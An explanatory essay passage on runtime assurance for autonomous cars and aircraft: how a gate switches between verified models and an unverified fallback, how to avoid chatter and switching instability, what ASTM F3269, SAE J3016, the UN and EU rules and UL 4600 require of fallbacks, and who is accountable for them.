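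A model can also fit because the car hasn't braked hard enough to test it. If the car brakes at 2 m/s² and slows as expected, the road provides at least 2 m/s² of grip, but the ice also provided that much. The gate would have to measure braking at 5 m/s² to readmit the wet-road model and 8 m/s² to readmit the dry-road model.

Braking that hard just to test the road would be dangerous with traffic behind. The car can instead rely for a while on its coarse model, which guarantees only 1.5 m/s² of braking. Stopping from 20 m/s then requires 133 m of clear road, but stopping from 10 m/s requires only 33 m, so slowing down is the easiest way to regain a useful guarantee. Relying on the coarse model is also wise because the trip has just shown that the road can be icy, which the dry-road proof assumes never happens.

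Runtime assurance systems differ in how they hand control back. In what Hobbs and colleagues call an unlatched system, the main controller returns as soon as the backup is no longer needed. A latched system waits for a separate release condition, such as a fixed time, a particular position or a decision by a human operator. The F-16's system continues its recovery until the aircraft is on a collision-free course.

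The gate should latch, so that the car stays on the fallback until `may_resume` allows it to switch back. If the car's data show that a patch of ice caused the misfit, `may_resume` can depend on elapsed time and fresh evidence about the brakes. If nobody can explain the misfit, the car should park in a safe place until a person has reviewed the log. Once the car switches back, the guarantee applies only from then on, and it doesn't show that anything the fallback did was safe.

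### Why switching can itself be dangerous

Near the edge of the safe set, a small measurement error can change the decision at every step. Hobbs and colleagues warn that this rapid switching, called chatter, can wear out actuators, interrupt other components and make a car unpleasant to ride in. A common remedy is hysteresis, which makes the condition for switching back stricter than the condition for switching away. At 20 m/s, the car could lose its guarantee when the clear distance falls below 25 m and regain it only above 30 m, so a range error of 1 m couldn't make it switch back and forth. Similarly, the gate could reject a model when its residuals exceed 0.3 m/s and readmit it only after they have stayed below 0.1 m/s for several seconds.

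A minimum dwell time delays the switch back. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) uses one for a delivery robot with a learned main controller and a conventional backup. The main controller regains control only if the backup has been in charge for the full dwell time and the main controller's next command would keep the robot in the backup's safe region.

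The delay is there because two controllers that work well separately can make a system unstable when it alternates between them. Suppose a car has a small offset from the centre of its lane and a small heading error, each of size 1. At every step, controller A halves both errors but adds twice the old heading error to the offset. Controller B halves both errors but adds twice the old offset to the heading error.

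With A alone, the offset first rises to 2.5, then falls to 0.66 after five steps and continues towards zero. B alone does the same to the heading error. But if the car switches between them at every step, starting with A, the heading error is 5.25 after two steps and almost 24 after four. Each controller takes over just when the other has made one error temporarily large, and turns it into an even larger error of the other kind. The errors shrink towards zero if each controller runs for at least five steps before the next switch, but four steps are not quite enough.

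Stability alone doesn't make a vehicle safe. Jäger and colleagues point out that a robot can follow its path stably and still swing into an obstacle.

Switching can also be unsafe if each controller is safe only from its own set of states. A swerve may be safe when the next lane is clear, and braking may be safe when the car has 25 m to stop. If the car abandons the swerve halfway, 10 m from the obstacle, neither proof covers what happens next. The definition of P tests the car's current state because the gate must check that this state is in the safe set of the controller about to take over. A model of straight-line braking has no safe states for a car that is turning, so the gate won't interrupt a swerve just because the brakes seem to work again.

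The emergency response needs the same care, because braking at full force could make the car spin if the time limit expires in the middle of a swerve on ice. Each manoeuvre on the list should have its own ending, such as straightening the wheels before braking, much as every plan in Black-Box Simplex ends with a command that the vehicle can repeat indefinitely.

A dwell time should delay only a switch to a less restrictive mode. The car can wait in RETURN for several seconds before its main controller takes over again, but it should never have to wait before braking.

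## Would safety standards accept an unverified fallback?

A manufacturer that built such a gate would still need a regulator's approval. The main rules cover at length the component that takes over when the normal controller fails, but include much less on what to do when that component's own assumptions fail.

### Aircraft: the backup has to be assured

The closest match is ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21, 2021), which ASTM wrote mainly for drones and lists as active. It covers runtime assurance for any "complex function", such as a neural network autopilot, that its makers did not develop to accepted aerospace practice. As in the Simplex architecture, a monitor can hand control to a backup, which ASTM calls the recovery function. This backup must be assured, meaning there is enough evidence of an acceptable level of rigor.

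*ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, explains how much rigor the working group had in mind while revising the practice. If the complex function does a job that would normally demand the highest development level, the monitor, the switch and the recovery function must all reach that level, but the complex function need not. The recovery function may perform less well than the complex function, but it must meet a stricter development standard.

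An unverified model therefore can't serve as a recovery function, although a human can. In one of the practice's examples, an autopilot that keeps learning in flight is backed up first by assured software and then by the pilot.

ASTM also defines where the protection applies:

`coverage = (R₁ ∪ R₂ ∪ …) ∩ (M₁ ∪ M₂ ∪ …)`

Each R is the set of operating points at which engineers have assured one recovery function, and each M is the set at which they have assured one monitor. The symbol ∪ joins sets, and ∩ keeps only the points they share. If engineers have assured a car's braking on roads that allow at least 5 m/s² of deceleration, and its monitor on roads that allow at least 3 m/s², the coverage includes only roads that allow at least 5 m/s².

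ASTM's practice requires the designer to ensure that the system operates only within its coverage, and anything outside that coverage is beyond the practice's scope. Nagarajan and colleagues suggest handling a gap in coverage by developing another monitor or recovery function, or by disallowing operation there. Neither remedy helps when a system detects the gap only after entering it. ASTM also doesn't require anyone to record or report a switch.

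One of the examples avoids much of the problem by not trying to save the aircraft. If a cargo drone from the German Aerospace Center leaves its permitted area, the system ends the flight before the drone can reach a populated area. A backup that only has to bring the drone down over empty land needs fewer assumptions about how the drone flies than one that has to save it.

European and US guidance on machine learning in aviation is less settled. Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026), in *GURU*, summarise it as a mixture of regulators' concept papers and roadmaps, plus a joint industry standard still in development. They find that these documents agree on putting a learned component behind an independently designed monitor, with hard limits and a human who can override it. From these and similar documents in other fields, they derive five requirements. One is explicit handling of inputs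 unlike the training data, and another is a documented life cycle, but none is a duty to report each switch. (Grosvenor and colleagues work for a company whose product follows this pattern, so they have an interest in finding agreement on it.)

### Cars: the fallback ends in a stop

In cars, a "fallback" is usually much more modest than an unverified model. SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), known as J3016, defines it as the response to a system failure or to leaving the operational design domain, the conditions the system was designed for. An automated fallback ends in a minimal risk condition, a stable stop. At Level 3 a person may have to take over, while at Levels 4 and 5 the system must be able to reach the stop by itself.

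J3016 only defines terms, so it does not require any level of assurance or any reporting. But it treats driving and performing the fallback as separate abilities, and notes that a car may briefly operate outside its design domain during the fallback.

In one of SAE's examples, which is similar to the car with weak brakes, a faulty brake caliper pulls a Level 4 car to the left. The system detects this, corrects the steering and continues in a limited "limp-home" mode until it can stop. SAE expects the car to handle changed physics here, but its taxonomy doesn't cover what evidence would show that it can.

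J3016 also describes a layer below the fallback. If a failure completely disables the driving system, a separate vehicle function brings the car to a controlled stop in its path. This function is very simple but still needs working brakes.

The first global rules for driverless vehicles, Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185, are more demanding. A UN forum approved them in June (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026), and they take effect in January 2027 (The Straits Times, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN*, 2026).

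Manufacturers must have their safety management audited, run credible tests and present structured evidence that their system poses no unreasonable risk. Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026) adds that they must monitor and report the system's performance in service and install a data storage system.

The structured evidence takes the form of a safety case. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Sidley, describes a safety case as an evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough to sell, used in place of a single performance figure.

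Under the UN rules, a fallback ends in a "mitigated risk condition". According to draft guidance listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the rules specify when a car must reach this condition, but not how. Under the guidance, the car should come to a full stop with the parking brake on. An unverified swerve followed by a stop might therefore qualify in principle, if the manufacturer could defend it in the safety case.

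Regulators might not hear about every such swerve, though. In a proposal listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), SAE noted that manufacturers must report a car's failure to reach a mitigated risk condition. That item doesn't require a report if the car reaches the condition in an unsafe place or comes into conflict with others on the way. A car could therefore use an unproved manoeuvre and stop without its manufacturer having to report it under that item.

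The European Union has had its own law since 2022, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426*, with a consolidated version from March 2026. Authorities approve the automated driving system as a whole against a technical annex. The law calls for a minimal-risk manoeuvre when the car can't continue within its design domain, and covers data recording and in-service reporting.

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, also relies on a safety case. It calls for the developer to argue how the product handles departures from its design domain and, once the product is in service, to track indicators that would reveal a false assumption. It doesn't prescribe how a fallback must work.

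| Document and status | Must the backup be assured? | Leaving approved conditions | Recording or reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASTM F3269-21, active | Yes, to the level its job demands | Designer must prevent it | No duty |
| SAE J3016, revised April 2021 | No level set | Fallback by person or system | No duty |
| UN rules, in effect from January 2027 | Left to the safety case | Mitigated risk condition | Data storage and in-service reports |
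| EU 2022/1426, in force | Approved with the whole system | Minimal-risk manoeuvre | Data recording and in-service reports |
| UL 4600, third edition 2023 | Left to the safety case | Developer must address it | In-service indicators |
| Aviation guidance on machine learning, partly in draft | Independent monitor and hard limits | Explicit handling of unfamiliar inputs | Documented life cycle |

### One use in 100 million hours

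Suppose a machine needs its fallback λ times an hour on average, and each use ends in catastrophe with probability p. The fallback then contributes λp catastrophes an hour. Hobbs and colleagues give the usual target in commercial aviation, where a failure counts as "extremely improbable" at one in a billion flight hours. So the requirement is

`λp ≤ 10⁻⁹`

If p is 0.1, the machine may use its fallback only once in 100 million hours, assuming nothing else on board uses up any of the allowance. Reducing p to 0.01 raises this to once in 10 million hours. A limit for cars might reasonably be looser, but even one 100 times looser would allow only one use in a million hours at p = 0.1.

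False alarms count as uses too. If each of the 18 false alarms an hour in the earlier example activated the fallback, p would have to be below one in 18 billion.

Both numbers are hard to measure. To show with 95% confidence that λ is below one in 100 million hours, a manufacturer needs about 300 million hours of driving without using the fallback. A fleet of 10,000 cars driving day and night would take more than three years, and any software update that changed the models or monitors would cast doubt on whether the earlier hours still count. The result would also depend on the weather in those years.

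Showing that p is below 0.1 takes 29 successes in a row. If the fallback is used once in 100 million hours, the same fleet would need about 33 years to record that many. Engineers can stage the tests instead, but only for conditions they have thought of.

The two numbers also depend on each other, because improving the verified models removes the cases that engineers understand and leaves the fallback with the worst ones. Suppose that nine out of every ten uses are on ice, where the fallback fails 2% of the time, and one follows a burst tyre, where it fails 82% of the time. Overall, p is 0.1. The manufacturer then adds a verified model for ice, so the car needs its fallback only a tenth as often. But every remaining use follows a burst tyre, so p rises to 0.82 and λp falls by only 18%.

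Fisher, Collins and colleagues note in *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems* that certification generally assumes a finite list of hazards that engineers can identify in advance and that doesn't change during the system's life. This assumption is the underlying problem for an unverified fallback, which is meant for hazards missing from that list.

### Claiming credit and installing it anyway

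A fallback can save lives even if it doesn't meet the limit. Suppose an aircraft runs out of verified models once in a million hours, and a fallback reduces the share of these events that end in catastrophe from half to a tenth. The rate of catastrophes then drops from 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁷ an hour, which is still 100 times the limit.

On a strict reading, the standards do not let a manufacturer claim credit for the fallback in its safety case. ASTM's components may not rely directly on anything unassured, so the manufacturer must close the gap in coverage or keep the aircraft out of those conditions. This rule is sound for safety claims, because a manufacturer that could claim credit for an untested p of 0.1 could use a guess to justify flying where it has no proof.

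On a more permissive reading, the manufacturer may install the fallback as uncredited mitigation, meaning that the safety case has to succeed without it. The fallback also can't interfere with any function the safety case relies on.

That condition is hard to meet. Spotorno and colleagues point out that putting a component in its own module does not show "freedom from interference", a term from the functional safety standard for road vehicles. Engineers must also analyse timing, memory and communication, and check for shared causes of failure, such as sensors that several components use. For example, if a large vision model on the same processor delays a braking command by 50 milliseconds, a car at 20 m/s travels another metre before it brakes.

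Some interference will remain however well engineers separate the software, because ASTM requires exactly one source of commands at all times. A fallback that steers the car therefore displaces whatever would otherwise control it. So the condition can only mean that the fallback never acts while an assured function is still available.

Even if the manufacturer claims no benefit from the fallback, it must also count the harm the fallback could do. Suppose the aircraft's fallback also activates by mistake once every 1,000 hours, when the normal backup would have been safe, and one in 1,000 of these activations ends in catastrophe. That adds 10⁻⁶ catastrophes per hour, making the aircraft more than twice as dangerous as it was without the fallback. The mechanism that switches to the fallback therefore needs the same assurance as the functions the fallback can displace, even though the fallback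 model itself has no assurance.

If the switch is assured, I find the permissive reading more convincing, because it keeps the strict rule about claims without forbidding a manoeuvre that might help when no assured option remains. But ASTM doesn't explicitly permit this. It treats operation outside the coverage as out of scope, so a manufacturer would have to persuade the regulator.

Certifiers may also be able to give a fallback partial credit. Nagarajan and colleagues cite earlier work on autopilots for small aircraft, which concluded that certifiers need not treat a complex function as a complete black box and can give some credit for assurance work already done on it. If regulators extended this to fallbacks, a manoeuvre tested on a skid pan could earn credit for use on similar ice, but not for use after a burst tyre.

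### Can a machine certify itself?

Fisher and colleagues use "self-certification" more narrowly than their title suggests, to mean checking whether a system is still within the bounds under which it was certified. They don't expect the system to re-certify itself, and they leave open how it would get back within those bounds. If a system could re-certify itself during operation, it would need an unproved fallback less often.

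Their design contains two models for this purpose. A safety model holds the assumptions and limits from the safety case, and a self model describes how each component should behave. If a sensor sends only 10 readings a second instead of the expected 20, the system can detect the fault, notify an operator and rely on other sensors. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that the fault is often harder to detect when a sensor sends wrong readings at the right rate.

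Re-certification is partly a legal problem. Fisher and colleagues define certification as a decision by an independent body, so a car cannot re-certify itself by proving a new theorem about its brakes. Grosvenor and colleagues object on technical grounds that a learned model's own confidence, though it counts as evidence, cannot replace an independent check.

A regulator could instead approve the updating method in advance. For the braking car, that would mean certifying the general stopping formula and the procedure for measuring the brakes. ASTM already allows limits that change during operation, as long as the designer determines them during design. Advance approval would suit the adaptive shields well, but not a car that has to generate new equations of motion.

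### Who made the decision?

Software may make the switch within two seconds, but people decide in advance what triggers it and which manoeuvres it can use. ASTM addresses most of its system-level requirements to the designer, the person or organisation responsible for designing, developing or integrating the system. The UN rules make the manufacturer responsible for testing, evidence and reporting. Under both, the company that approved the fallback would be the natural one to hold accountable for it.

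The company that runs the fleet also shares responsibility. In SAE's terms, a dispatching entity checks that a driverless car is ready before sending it out. If the company knowingly sends cars onto icy roads that their verified models don't cover, it has chosen to rely on the fallback. However, SAE warns that words like "driver" and "operator" may have different legal meanings, so J3016 doesn't determine who pays after a crash.

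Both companies would find it convenient to name a human supervisor as the responsible person. Grosvenor and colleagues describe an AI airspace management system that the US Federal Aviation Administration began using in September 2026, under which air traffic controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart. That is reasonable where controllers have the time and authority to overrule the software. But a remote operator who sees "no safety guarantee" two seconds before a swerve doesn't have the time or information to make a real decision.

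The safety case should name whoever approved the fallback's triggers and its list of manoeuvres, and the car's log should record which approved version was running. Regulators should receive that log directly, because Cruise's written report left out the most important part of its crash.
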